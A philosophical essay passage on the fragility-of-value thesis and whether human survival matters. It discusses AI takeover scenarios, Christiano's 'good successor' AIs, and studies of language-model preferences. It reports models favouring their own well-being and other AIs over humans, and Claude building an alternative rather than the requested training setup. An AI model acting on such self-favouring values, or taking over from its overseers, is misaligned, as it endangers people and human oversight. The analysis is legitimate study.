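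A comparative version of the claim might still hold for hedonists. Greenblatt suggests that two agents could both try to create good experiences and still disagree so much about which are best that each would get less than a hundredth as much value from the other's choices as from its own. A civilization of happy paperclip makers that arose by accident might do even worse, containing almost none of the value of the best possible future even if it held more happiness than there has ever been on Earth. People who call a future nearly worthless should say whether they mean that it contains little value or that it contains little compared with what was possible.

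Desire theories seem to allow even more kinds of aliens to have welfare, because some versions don't require consciousness. But a paperclip maximizer's desire is about the world, not itself. If a woman who wants a distant forest to survive is no better off when it does, the maximizer may be no better off when it gets its paperclips. Even if every satisfied desire counts, a galaxy of paperclips might benefit only one being. How much that adds to total welfare depends on how we compare the strength of its desire with the strength of billions of people's desires, and on whether a million copies of the same program count as one being or a million.

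Yudkowsky's claim is most plausible under objective-list theories. If the list contains friendship, knowledge and autonomy, contented beings who do nothing but make paperclips have rather poor lives. Aliens with friendships and sciences would have much better lives, however odd their goals. But if we take the list from human judgement, humans regain authority as specifiers, even if every being can benefit from the goods on it. If what is good for a creature depends on its own nature, as some philosophers think, an alien might flourish in ways that no human list includes.

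## What the fragility thesis shows about human survival

The fragility thesis is about the goals that shape a future. A conclusion about whether human beings must survive requires at least one more premise. Yudkowsky and Soares warn both that advanced AI would kill everyone and that it would leave the distant future nearly worthless. Someone who hears both warnings may miss the distinction and assume that human extinction would be terrible because nothing good could come after it.

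### The thesis as a conditional

For any future *x*, let *I(x)* mean that the goals shaping *x* include a detailed and reliable inheritance from human values, and let *V(x)* mean that *x* contains a good deal of worth. Yudkowsky's claim is then

if not I(x), then not V(x).

This is equivalent to "if V(x), then I(x)", so inheritance is a necessary condition for a worthwhile future. Now let *H(x)* mean that humans are alive in *x*. *H* appears nowhere in the thesis. To conclude that every worthwhile future contains humans, we would need a link such as

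if I(x), then H(x),

which would take us from *V* to *I* and then from *I* to *H*.

A future can inherit human values only if humans once existed, but the word "inheritance" doesn't imply that they still do. Similarly, a woman usually inherits her grandmother's house after her grandmother has died.

A necessary condition also guarantees very little. A violin has to be in tune for a performance to be good, but many people play tuned violins badly, and the need for tuning has no bearing on who should play.

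*Value is Fragile* states part of its claim as a probability. Yudkowsky says a future that breaks with human morals will "with very high probability" be dull. On this version, P(V | not I), the chance of a good future if human values don't shape it, is close to zero. The thesis doesn't settle P(V | I), the chance if human values do shape it, or P(V | I and not H), the chance if they do and no humans are alive. Someone who accepts the thesis could put that last probability at 5% or at 95%.

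Strengthening the thesis wouldn't make human survival necessary for a good future either. If inheriting human values were sufficient for a good future as well as necessary, every future shaped by those values would be good, including those with no humans in them.

### What follows for the four futures

| Future | Do human values shape it? | What the thesis implies |
|---|---|---|
| Both kept | Yes | It may be good. |
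| Humans kept, values lost | Only in a small region | It is almost worthless on the cosmic scale. |
| Values kept, humans lost | Yes | It may be good. |
| Both lost | No | It is almost worthless. |

Humans could plausibly survive but lose their influence. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offers a guess that, if AIs take over, about half of the people then living would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction is around 25%, so some humans would survive in roughly three out of four takeovers. The AIs might care a little about keeping people alive, or other powerful beings, such as aliens, might compensate them for doing so.

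Suppose ten billion people live long and happy lives around the Sun while AIs with unrelated goals take everything else. In *Losing the Future*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a disaster on Earth could affect at most a few billion galaxies. If there are three billion, with a hundred billion stars each, people would keep one star in 300 billion billion. This future would be almost worthless compared with what all those stars could have supported. It would still have substantial value to the people in it, which is consistent with the thesis because human values still shape the region where they live.

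On the cosmic scale, this future is barely different from one in which the AIs also take the Sun and everyone dies, because both are worth nearly nothing. Yet ten billion people die in the second future, and hardly anyone would call that negligible. If we object to the killing, our objection must therefore rest on something other than the fragility thesis.

The fragility thesis allows for an excellent future in which human values survive but humans don't. The successors might raise children of some kind, write poetry, and treat one another fairly. They might also fail, since humans have always had human values and have still fought wars over misunderstandings and cut down forests they needed. Successors with the same values could make the same mistakes with better tools. The thesis also gives no reason to rate successors who peacefully outlived us above successors who began by poisoning us,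 if the civilizations they built were otherwise alike.

### Whether a faithful successor would keep us

Perhaps the missing link is in the values themselves. People love their friends and families and want them to live, so a successor that truly inherited human values would want this too. As an argument:

1. The pattern includes love for particular people who are now alive, and a wish that they go on living.
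2. A faithful successor gives each part of the pattern the weight that humans would give it.
3. Nothing else in the pattern outweighs this part.
4. So a faithful successor that can keep these people alive will do so.

The first premise is hard to deny as a description of what people want today. A technical problem is that "my children" may refer to different children once someone else holds the value, but I will assume that the successor cares about the same ones.

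The third premise is more plausible than it may seem, because keeping people alive would take a tiny share of a successor's resources. If the successor gives up only one star in 300 billion billion by leaving the solar system alone, and the value it gets from its other goals is proportional to the number of stars it has, then giving existing people even a billionth of the total weight in its values would be more than enough to protect them.

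A second version of the argument relies on a norm rather than love. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "cosmic paradox of tolerance". People who want a varied universe can't hand it to a mind that would kill its neighbours or prevent them from existing. A successor that inherited this attitude would leave room for humans as it would for aliens, without needing particular affection for us. This version also avoids the technical problem, since "don't kill your neighbours" is fairly easy to copy between minds.

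Both versions depend on the successor having the relevant part of the pattern, and a successor that nearly matches the pattern could still lack that part. An encyclopedia-style entry called *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page in the supplement, argues similarly that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, and that most ways of having slightly humanlike preferences don't give humanity even a slightly nice future.

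Tractors took over horses' work, but there are still many horses because some people enjoy having them around. These people want actual horses. If they wanted only something warm to ride, engineers might eventually offer them something better. Similarly, an AI that had learned to like human conversation might prefer puppets that talked more entertainingly than we do, and our atoms would be useful for making them. The AI wouldn't keep us alive even though doing so would take few resources, because not even a billionth of its concern would be for us.

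A successor might inherit curiosity, friendship, humour and fairness among its own kind, but no concern for the people who made it. It might then kill them and build a magnificent civilization. The fragility thesis implies that this civilization is almost worthless only if concern for existing people is one of the parts of human value whose loss ruins everything, and Yudkowsky never claims that every part is like this. A successor may therefore need to inherit more of our values to keep us alive than to create a good future.

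The pattern may also change. Yudkowsky says that a successor must inherit the standards by which people criticise their morals, and these could lead it away from partiality. Someone who thinks longer about ethics sometimes concludes that strangers matter as much as friends. If a successor concluded that possible beings matter as much as actual ones, it might decide that the solar system could be put to better use than keeping us alive. People would disagree about whether this change had improved human values or corrupted them.

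So the content argument can protect existing people from a successor that is faithful in the right respects. It offers less protection to the species, because loving one's daughter is different from loving the humanity that might exist in ten thousand years.

### Humans as the only copy

A different argument treats human minds as a record of what counts as improvement. According to *Value is Fragile*, moving beyond present human values in a good direction requires a criterion of improvement, which is physically represented "in our brains, and our brains alone". If that is right, and a good future needs something that acts on this criterion, then destroying human brains before anything else has a copy of it would destroy almost all of the future's worth.

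This argument is valid, and it depends on the fragility thesis. If value were robust, so that nearly any intelligent mind would build something worthwhile, losing the record wouldn't matter much. So anyone who accepts the thesis has a strong reason to keep humans alive for now, even if they are indifferent to human welfare.

But it is the reason a librarian has for protecting the only manuscript of a play. Once reliable copies exist, the play no longer depends on the manuscript, though she may still love it.

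If the complexity thesis is right, the copying is harder but still possible. Another entry, *Complexity of value*, describes writing an AI that would do the right things "without further looking at humans", so its makers would have to put in everything it needed beforehand. According to the entry, the AI's preferences would then have to contain a large amount of data, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The digits of pi go on forever, but a short program can generate them, so their complexity is low. On this view, no short program can generate human values. A long program is still finite, though, and a machine could store it.

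Some critics of Yudkowsky think we are already close to having an accurate record of human values inside an AI. They argue that if evolution put human values into the genome, those values can't contain more information than the genome does, and the language model GPT-4 was about a thousand times larger. They also think that GPT-4 represented human values quite accurately. The argument about size isn't conclusive, because people also get values from their parents, languages and experiences, which aren't in the genome. And a record of human values inside an AI is of little use if the AI has different goals, as the paperclip maximizer does.

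The custody argument supports preserving the record rather than the people, even before anyone makes a good copy. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that wants to preserve its history. It might keep our brains in amber, or store a digital file of how our atoms used to be arranged. They don't consider either a good outcome, but the file would satisfy the custody argument if someone could later read the pattern from it.

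The argument also doesn't protect everyone. If two people's values overlap heavily, the second person adds little to the record, and a few million well-chosen people might contain nearly all of it. A curator who cared only about the record could let billions die. The danger would also increase as alignment research succeeded, because once a machine had learned what humans value, such a curator would have no reason to keep any of them.

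### Humans as the ones who correct mistakes

Someone who accepts all this may reply that a copy of human values is never finished, because its makers will have got things wrong and even a perfect copy of what people value today would leave out what they would have learned later. If small flaws can ruin the future and only living people can find and fix them, then living people remain necessary after the copy is made.

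Yudkowsky and Soares agree that standards must be able to change. They say it would be dystopian to lock a civilization forever into the values of 21st-century humans, and they ask readers to imagine that someone had frozen morality thousands of years ago. An AI that copied Athenian values in 400 BC would have learned much about courage and friendship, but it would also have kept slaves permanently.

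However, people rejected slavery by drawing on other things they already believed, including ideas about suffering and fairness. Yudkowsky describes moral change this way: people abandon an old rule because some higher rule requires it. He also includes these higher rules in what a good future must inherit. A country that adopts another country's constitution, including the procedure for amending it, can make its own amendments without the other country's permission. Similarly, a successor that had inherited our means of moral criticism could correct itself, and the premise that only living humans can make such corrections would be false.

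It is hard to know whether the successor has inherited the amendment procedure correctly. If it hasn't, it may make things worse with each amendment while believing that it is making progress. The obvious test is to compare its judgements with those of people who have thought about the same cases. People are needed to check the copy after it exists, so human correction should remain useful for longer than the human record does.

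Human correction may not remain useful forever. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that we would find it difficult to instruct a truly superintelligent AI sensibly, whether or not it wanted to follow our instructions. If ants could send us messages, they might tell us that they like sugar and dislike floods, but they couldn't tell us whether to lower interest rates. Our ability to correct a successor AI might fade in the same way, just as the AI began making decisions about whole galaxies.

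Nobody can yet say when this would happen. It might happen a few years after the first superintelligence, or people might improve their own minds and keep up for centuries. The loss would also be uneven. Just as the ants could still tell us that we had flooded their nest, people might still know that a successor was making them miserable even if they could no longer judge its plans for distant stars. We may therefore keep the ability to correct a successor longest on how our own lives are going, which is our concern as bearers of value.

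Besides surviving, at least some humans would have to keep real influence, because people who live comfortably but have no say in what happens elsewhere can't correct anything. But a panel of a thousand thoughtful people might spot most of the mistakes that eight billion would, and the argument gives no reason to keep the rest alive.

### Whether those who give value must have it

The arguments so far treat people as useful to the pattern, or as objects of it. A follower of Immanuel Kant might object that people also have value as specifiers. If things are valuable because people choose them, then surely the people who choose them are valuable too.

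Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates a version of this argument that she first published in 1986 as an interpretation of Kant. It goes roughly like this:

1. A rational being can't decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good.
2. Most of our ends are things we happen to want, and wanting something doesn't make it valuable in itself.
3. So when we take our ends to be good, we attribute to ourselves the power to make them good by rationally choosing them.
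4. In doing so, we attribute a fundamental kind of value to ourselves.
5. Every other rational being can say the same, so we must value them as well.

Korsgaard concluded in her earlier work that rational nature must be "something of unconditional value" (quoted in Ridge, *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*). If that is right, being a specifier in this sense is enough to make someone matter.

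An obvious objection to the fourth step is that the source of something need not share its properties. The sun is a condition of all life on Earth, and it isn't alive. Korsgaard now says that she doesn't need a general principle about sources. On her account, valuing a person consists in treating that person's interests and choices as worth promoting or respecting. If I treat my plan to learn the cello as worth my time simply because it matters to me, I am already valuing myself.

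Korsgaard uses the example of citizenship to explain why I should value anyone else. If I claim the right to vote because I am a citizen, I must accept that you have that right too if you are a citizen. She reads Kant as treating the power of rational choice in the same way, as a standing that gives certain rights to everyone who has that power. On this reading, using force against someone is like taking away her vote, and deceiving her is like tampering with her ballot.

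This would protect people for much longer than the custody argument does, because even an AI that knew everything a person would ever choose would have no right to get rid of her and cast her vote itself. It also couldn't justify killing eight billion people by creating a trillion successors who wanted the space, since a majority can't take away the minority's votes.

But Kant's "humanity" is the power to set ends through reason, and a successor could have it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes several kinds of agency. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse these states, and a rational agent can assess them. A machine that pursued paperclips but could never ask whether they were worth pursuing might be only an intentional agent. Korsgaard thinks humans are the only animals able to examine the grounds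 of their own actions. If a successor could do so, then by her argument it would have the same standing as humans, even if it cared about very different things.

It might not even have to feel anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, reach a related conclusion from John Rawls's political philosophy. For Rawls, a person is anyone with two abilities, one to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation, the other to form and pursue an idea of what makes a life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI without sentience could in principle have both. They don't believe that current systems do, and they expect that someone would have to design such a system deliberately. They also deny that artificial persons should automatically be treated like natural ones. An AI might have a quite different kind of identity and different conditions for continuing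 to exist, so its claims might be different too. For instance, switching off an AI that someone will restart tomorrow may not be much like killing a human.

Korsgaard also makes a second claim, which extends value beyond rational beings. She argues that when we choose food, comfort, freedom from pain and the welfare of our young, and treat them as good, we value ourselves as creatures for whom things can go well or badly. Other animals are such creatures too. The claim also helps explain why infants matter, since things can go well or badly for them before they can take part in Kant's imaginary legislature. Critics respond that we may value our animal interests only because they are the interests of rational beings, in which case the argument would not extend to other animals.

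The foundations of the argument are still disputed. Kerstein (2001), in *Korsgaard's Kantian Arguments for the Value of Humanity*, argues that neither of the two versions he examines succeeds, though he doesn't deny that humanity is valuable. In the earlier version, an end is good only if achieving it doesn't prevent others from achieving it too. Kerstein imagines Fran, who wants to be the sole winner of an accordion competition. Her end fails this test, but he doesn't see why she must conclude that she has no reason to act at all. *The Value of Humanity* observes that Korsgaard's argument relies heavily on her separate case against realism about value. This reliance is serious because if music is good whether or not anyone chooses it, we don't need a chooser to explain its goodness. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant himself thought people are special because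 they confer value on what they choose.

The argument also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's own theory of "right". In that theory, human minds determine what the word means, but humans don't make things good by choosing them. Someone could accept the whole fragility thesis and still reject Korsgaard's premises.

If the Kantian argument works, it forbids killing people who want to live but, like Regan's rights, doesn't require humanity to continue. When Korsgaard thinks of our value as a standing, she even finds it unclear why a person couldn't use that standing to choose her own death.

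### The two reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that it matters both whether current humans are killed and what happens in the future. They call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", without relying on the fragility thesis to explain why killing people is wrong. They would like people to build minds that surpass us one day, but they compare killing everyone who stands in the way of such a vision to the behaviour of a supervillain. The loss of the far future is a second reason not to wipe out humanity, and they support it with the claims about fragility and consciousness.

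Either reason could apply without the other. If a wise and joyful successor murdered everyone and then filled the galaxies with flourishing minds, the murder would be wrong for the first reason, but there would be little to object to on the second. If an AI left everyone on Earth in comfort but turned the other stars into something pointless, only the second would apply.

Soares combines the two losses in a 2023 parable. An AI engineer isn't worried about his machine's values, because he expects them to be complex and he likes complexity. The machine becomes superintelligent and burns every human being for fuel. It also burns the children of young alien civilizations and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows have the complexity the engineer likes, since no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is watching them. The deaths would still be terrible if the shows were good and had an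 audience.

*Losing the Future* argues that the danger to people now alive should be enough to stop the race to superintelligence. It discusses the galaxies for readers who worry that protecting human life means "selfishly prioritizing today's minds" over future ones. It says there is no real conflict, because backing off from superintelligence is best for both present people and the future. This may be true of the AI the paper predicts, which would be both deadly and dull. But the argument doesn't settle how much of one good to give up for the other if the two did conflict.

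A hostile critic reads them quite differently. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* calls the book propaganda for a vision in which a new posthuman species usurps humanity and spreads through space, and accuses it of slyly avoiding the subject. The critic is right that the authors aren't opposed to superintelligence as such, but they write openly in the supplement that humanity should build it someday. The book also discusses artificial minds. Huntington (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review for *Family Medicine*, quotes a passage saying that a mechanical mind could feel joy if people carefully crafted it to.

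The word "usurp" is less fair. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that "humans (or our descendants)" will live alongside strange new civilizations, and they reject killing people to get there. But the phrase in brackets leaves room for the species to change. Their first reason protects people who are alive and would be killed, but it doesn't commit them to keeping the species as it is. If everyone now living had as long a life as they wanted, and their descendants gradually became something we wouldn't recognise as human, neither reason would count against this change, provided those descendants still cared about one another and had some fun.

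## Having humanlike values and valuing humans

Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome descendants or successors who care about one another. But beings can care about one another without caring about us, and someone who predicts that a successor will "share human values" could mean either kind of caring. The phrase can describe the kinds of things a successor wants, the people it wants them for, or what its own life is like.

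### Three ways to share the pattern

A successor might hold the same *kinds* of values as we do. People want to be comfortable, love their children and enjoy a good joke, and this successor wants comfort for itself, loves its own offspring and enjoys jokes that only its friends understand. It might instead want the same things *for the same people*. If Anna wants her son Leo to recover from an illness, this successor wants Leo to recover too. Or its life might *contain* what humans prize, such as friendship, knowledge and beauty, regardless of what it wants.

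Each of these can occur alone. A civilization of machines might long for friendship and loving families but compete so fiercely for electricity that hardly any of them has either. They hold our kinds of values, but their lives contain little that we would prize, and they want nothing for Anna or Leo. A machine nurse might wish only for Leo to get well. It wants what Anna wants, but it has no friends, no curiosity and no wishes for itself. Other beings might care only about beating their rivals, in contests that happen to require music, mathematics and athletic grace. Their days are full of things that people admire, but they see these things only as ways to win and have never heard of us.

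Someone who sees humans as specifiers will probably want a successor that both seeks and finds friendship, so that it has our kinds of values and its life contains what we prize. Someone who worries about Anna and Leo needs a successor that wants good things for them in particular, or at least won't harm them. It is easy to mistake evidence that an AI is humanlike in one of these respects for evidence of the others.

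### Values that refer to their holder

Some human values are indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. If someone copies such a value into an AI, the value's object changes, so the AI could want the same kinds of things people want without wanting them for the same people.

Suppose Anna has 100 units of resources. She gives her own welfare a weight of 0.6, her family's welfare 0.3 and the general good 0.1. Suppose also that spending has logarithmic returns, so that doubling the amount spent on something always adds the same benefit. Going from 1 unit to 2 then helps as much as going from 30 to 60. If she spends *x* on herself, *y* on her family and *z* on the general good, she wants to maximize

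0.6 ln x + 0.3 ln y + 0.1 ln z, where x + y + z = 100.

A little more spending on herself adds value at a rate of 0.6/x. The rates for her family and the general good are 0.3/y and 0.1/z. If one rate were higher than another, she could do better by moving some resources to the use with the higher rate. At the best division, therefore,

0.6/x = 0.3/y = 0.1/z.

The amounts must be proportional to the weights, so the 100 units divide into 60, 30 and 10. All three rates then equal 0.01, and she gains nothing by moving any units.

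Suppose engineers copy Anna's values into an AI that controls the 100 units. If they copy the values *by type*, "my welfare" refers to the AI's welfare and "my family" to whatever the AI counts as its kin. If they copy them *by reference*, the words still refer to Anna and her family.

| Who receives the resources | Anna decides | AI with her values by type | AI with her values by reference |
|---|---|---|---|
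| Anna | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Anna's family | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| The AI | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| The AI's kin | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| The general good | 10 | 10 | 10 |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such weights and people surely differ. But an engineer who compared the psychology of the copy by type with Anna's could find no defect in the copy. It is exactly as selfish and generous as she is, and it spends 90 units on itself and its kin.

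Anna can still benefit from the 10 units for the general good, though perhaps not by much. If that share is split equally among 10 billion humans and 990 billion AIs, humans get 1% of it, so a mind with thoroughly human motives would give all of humanity 0.1 of the 100 units. A total utilitarian might not object, provided the AIs got as much welfare from the resources as Anna's family would have. The neutrality argument in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* rests on similar reasoning.

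The division also depends on assumptions about returns and kinship. If returns were linear, every unit Anna spent on herself would add 0.6, and she would keep all 100, as would the AI with her values by type. But such an AI might count humans as kin because it learned from them. If it gave us a third of the weight it gives its family, we would receive 10 more units.

Copying by reference also has problems. When Anna dies, the AI's largest weight is on someone who is no longer alive. If "my family" refers to a list of people alive today, her great-grandchildren aren't on it, so the engineers would have to decide whether the value refers to the people on that list or to her descendants in general. The AI also gets nothing for itself except a share of the general good. That is fine if it has no welfare, but if it does, a population of such AIs might spend their lives serving people who gave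 them very little in return.

### A successor we would be glad to have

In 2018, Christiano considered which unaligned AIs we should be happy to see flourish. Under his narrow definition of alignment, an unaligned AI follows its own preferences, which might still lead to a good universe.

He calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If a future with aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth

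0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90,

so a good successor would have to produce a future worth more than 90. This is a demanding standard, although it would be a little easier to meet if the gamble could lead to something worse than an empty universe. Christiano mostly leaves aside what would happen to people on Earth and considers what the AI would do with the other stars and galaxies. His question is therefore about whether a successor meets our standard, and an AI could pass while treating existing people badly.

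Christiano distinguishes being able to suffer, which would give us a reason not to mistreat an AI, from having preferences that we should be glad to see satisfied. Sympathetic people may confuse the two. He worries that arguments for compassion towards AIs will persuade people to accept whatever AIs choose to do. The danger would grow if companies learned to build AIs that seem especially sympathetic.

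Christiano thinks comparing AIs to corporations is as realistic as comparing them to children, though he considers neither comparison accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximizing something like profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be valuable. The corporate comparison shows that people can make something that pursues goals few of them would choose.

Christiano also argues that an unaligned AI could be a good successor. Part of his case is the golden rule. If we would want aliens to treat us well when they had all the power, we have some reason to treat them well too. He develops this with a scenario he admits is implausible and, in places, insane. People simulate Earth until evolution produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and hand over control. Because the simulated people run on computers, they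 might think about a thousand times faster than we do, and he expects them to face less risk of destroying themselves.

If every civilization did this, each would give up its home and receive another from whoever had simulated it. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better than having everyone accept a 10% risk of extinction. But a selfish civilization could keep its home and also take the one it was offered, so he adds a test that we should give control only to a simulated civilization that would make the same offer in our position. If one civilization in ten passes, we may have to run the simulation about ten times, which takes more resources but doesn't change the plan's logic. We also have a self-interested reason to be generous, because we might be inside such a simulation, with someone judging whether we would pass.

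The test is hard to apply. A commenter pointed out that the simulated civilization would eventually use simulations and AI in its own decisions, so we couldn't just run it to the end and watch. We would have to predict what strange beings would do in circumstances we couldn't reproduce. Christiano thought it would help a good deal to rerun their history under many conditions, and perhaps to recruit some of them to explain the others.

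The simulated people could share our kinds of values, since similar pressures would have shaped them, but they wouldn't love Anna or Leo. Unlike the copy by type, Christiano's test checks for generosity towards another civilization. That generosity might also extend to the humans who handed over control, though willingness to exchange homes is only indirect evidence that it would.

Another commenter objected that if we are glad to give an AI the universe, its values must be close enough to ours for us to call it aligned. This dispute is largely about the word "aligned", since an AI can seek what we would approve of without taking instructions from us, and Christiano's sense of "unaligned" includes such an AI.

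Christiano still prefers aligned AI, even to an unaligned AI that is probably a good successor. His main reason is *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until we know more. Suppose that a successor has an equal chance of producing a future worth 80 or 10, and that we could produce one worth 60 ourselves with aligned AI. Handing over control now is worth 45 on average. If we first build aligned AI, use it to learn which kind of successor we have, and hand over control only to the better kind, the average is

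0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70.

This is better than both handing over now and never handing over. The invented numbers are based on the assumptions that we lose nothing by waiting, that we would learn the answer, and that we would give up power once we knew we should, which may be the hardest part.

For Christiano, then, a good successor is a backup plan in case alignment proves too difficult. In 2018 he was very unsure how good a typical unaligned AI would be. He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25% of the expected value lost by failing at alignment, but he thought more reflection could lower this to zero or raise it above 90%.

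### What language models choose

Companies have trained language models on vast amounts of human writing, and researchers have tried to find out which values these models acquired. In the best-known study, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models choices among 500 possible outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and a right for AIs to own property. The models had to answer only "A" or "B". One question was a choice between saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, since some models tend to choose the same letter when they are indifferent.

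They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much the choices fluctuate. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal bell curve. If two outcomes have the same average, the model should pick each half the time. If *x* is ahead by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should pick *x* about 76% of the time.

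Larger models' choices fitted utility scores better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Capable models from different companies also had increasingly similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the companies train on overlapping data. If so, the models may be learning a common set of evaluations from human text, which would somewhat support the idea that training transfers part of the pattern.

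The content of the evaluations was less reassuring. To compare human lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve to each group of lives,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* vary from group to group. They could then find how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was willing to trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In a similar comparison of years of good-quality life, it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of certain humans.

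This resembles Anna's values copied by type, with the AI favouring itself and similar AIs. In another test, the researchers scored outcomes by how much they would help an AI spread copies of itself or of similar AIs. The models' utilities had a moderate positive correlation with these scores. But larger models also tended to disfavour outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, so the results don't fit an AI that wants whatever would help similar AIs.

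The exchange rates are also sensitive to small errors in *b*. If *a* is 1 for two groups, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the difference between their values of *b*. A difference of 2.3 produces a rate of ten to one, and an error of 0.7 in that difference would halve or double the rate. Fitted utilities in the study ran from about −3 to 3, so 0.7 isn't a large error. The finding that GPT-4o ranked some lives below others is therefore more reliable than the figure of ten to one.

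*ABHBench* (2026) tests the conflict between humans and AIs more directly, with a trolley problem in which the model plays an android and must decide whether to sacrifice another android to save a human. Other versions replace the human with information that could save human lives. *ABHBench* argues that a mere tool would always sacrifice the android. An AI with human values by reference should usually save the human too, whereas one that had them by type might protect its own kind, as many people would. But such loyalty is hard to distinguish from role-play, because a model trained on a lot of science fiction may just be writing what an android would do in a story.

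*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines how models treat other models during assigned work. When Anthropic's Claude worked as a researcher, it voiced concern for the welfare of the models it was studying 45% of the time and acted to protect them 56% of the time. Google's Gemini showed almost no such regard. These actions are better evidence of a model's values than its choice between two given options, but the model's motives can still be unclear. When someone asked Claude to train a model to give positive reports about its own welfare, Claude built a more honest alternative 94% of the time. It often gave scientific validity as its reason and only occasionally mentioned the model's welfare.

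### Why stated choices are weak evidence

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected their results by translating the questions, introducing typing errors, relabelling the options and placing some questions after long passages of software code. The rankings stayed much the same. But none of these changes made the choice part of a different task. A person might answer a question about foreign aid the same way in French and English, but differently in a job interview than in a pub.

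*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models ranked 50 outcomes the same way in different contexts. The models made their choices with no stated purpose or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video diary. Broad rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Saving a life still ranked above receiving money, and money above debt. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and rankings among outcomes about animals, human lives and the AI's own survival were among the least stable.

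Exchange rates also varied with context. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates as ratios of utilities, with "no change" as zero, so they don't correspond exactly to the numbers of lives in the earlier study. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did this for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts.

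It is hard to tell from these results whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 values human life more than preventing the change to an AI. Some of the shifts may come from the model predicting what a teacher or a Reddit user would like to read, and the study doesn't separate this from a change in preferences. The video script also requires the model to write in the user's voice. So the shifts might reflect different audiences and speakers more than different values. The original measurements have the same problem, because a bare question is also a context, and the model may be predicting what the questioner expects.

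*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) takes a similar view and suggests treating a model more like a diverse population than a single person. On its account, what a model expresses depends on a hidden core of values, the situation, and the reasoning that connects them. This would explain why a model's answers can vary sharply without being random. It also means that even a thousand answers to similar questions may be weak evidence of what the model would do in other situations.

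A model might also rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring about the ones it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) first measured seven models' preferences about government policies and about saving lives across countries, religions and animal species. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices, so the preferences were coherent. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model ranked this outcome highly in some cases and low in others.

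If the preferences had worked as goals, the models should have written better entries for the outcomes they ranked higher. But other models, which judged the entries without knowing what was at stake, preferred those entries only 51.2% of the time, which is statistically no different from chance. The models were able to do better work, since entries written when the prompt urged them to make an effort won 77% of the time. Their work got worse when the prompt promised to fund something plainly harmful, so the consequences in a prompt could affect quality, but the models' own rankings of the other outcomes didn't.

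This doesn't show that the rankings are meaningless. A professional translator may prefer that her prize money go to a cat shelter rather than a dog shelter, yet translate equally well for either. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the largest models chose their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time when they could answer questions freely. But saying which painting to save from a fire is different from working to save it. An AI's answers on a questionnaire may not predict whether it will pursue its own well-being over a stranger's, or protect the stranger when it has a task to finish.

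Stated choices are therefore weak evidence of values, whether the answers are comforting or alarming. The studies provide decent evidence that training on human data gives models a broad, humanlike ranking of outcomes, but much less evidence about whose welfare a powerful model would promote if it could act on that ranking.

### What the developers ask for

To produce the values they want, companies rely on human text and also publish documents about how their models should behave. Two of these documents divide the roles somewhat differently.

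Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes values for the AI to hold and people for it to benefit. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest, thoughtful and caring, and to have these traits as part of its own character. It also wants Claude to help the people it works with and, through them, the wider world. Anthropic leaves open whether Claude has moral status, which would make Claude a bearer of value too.

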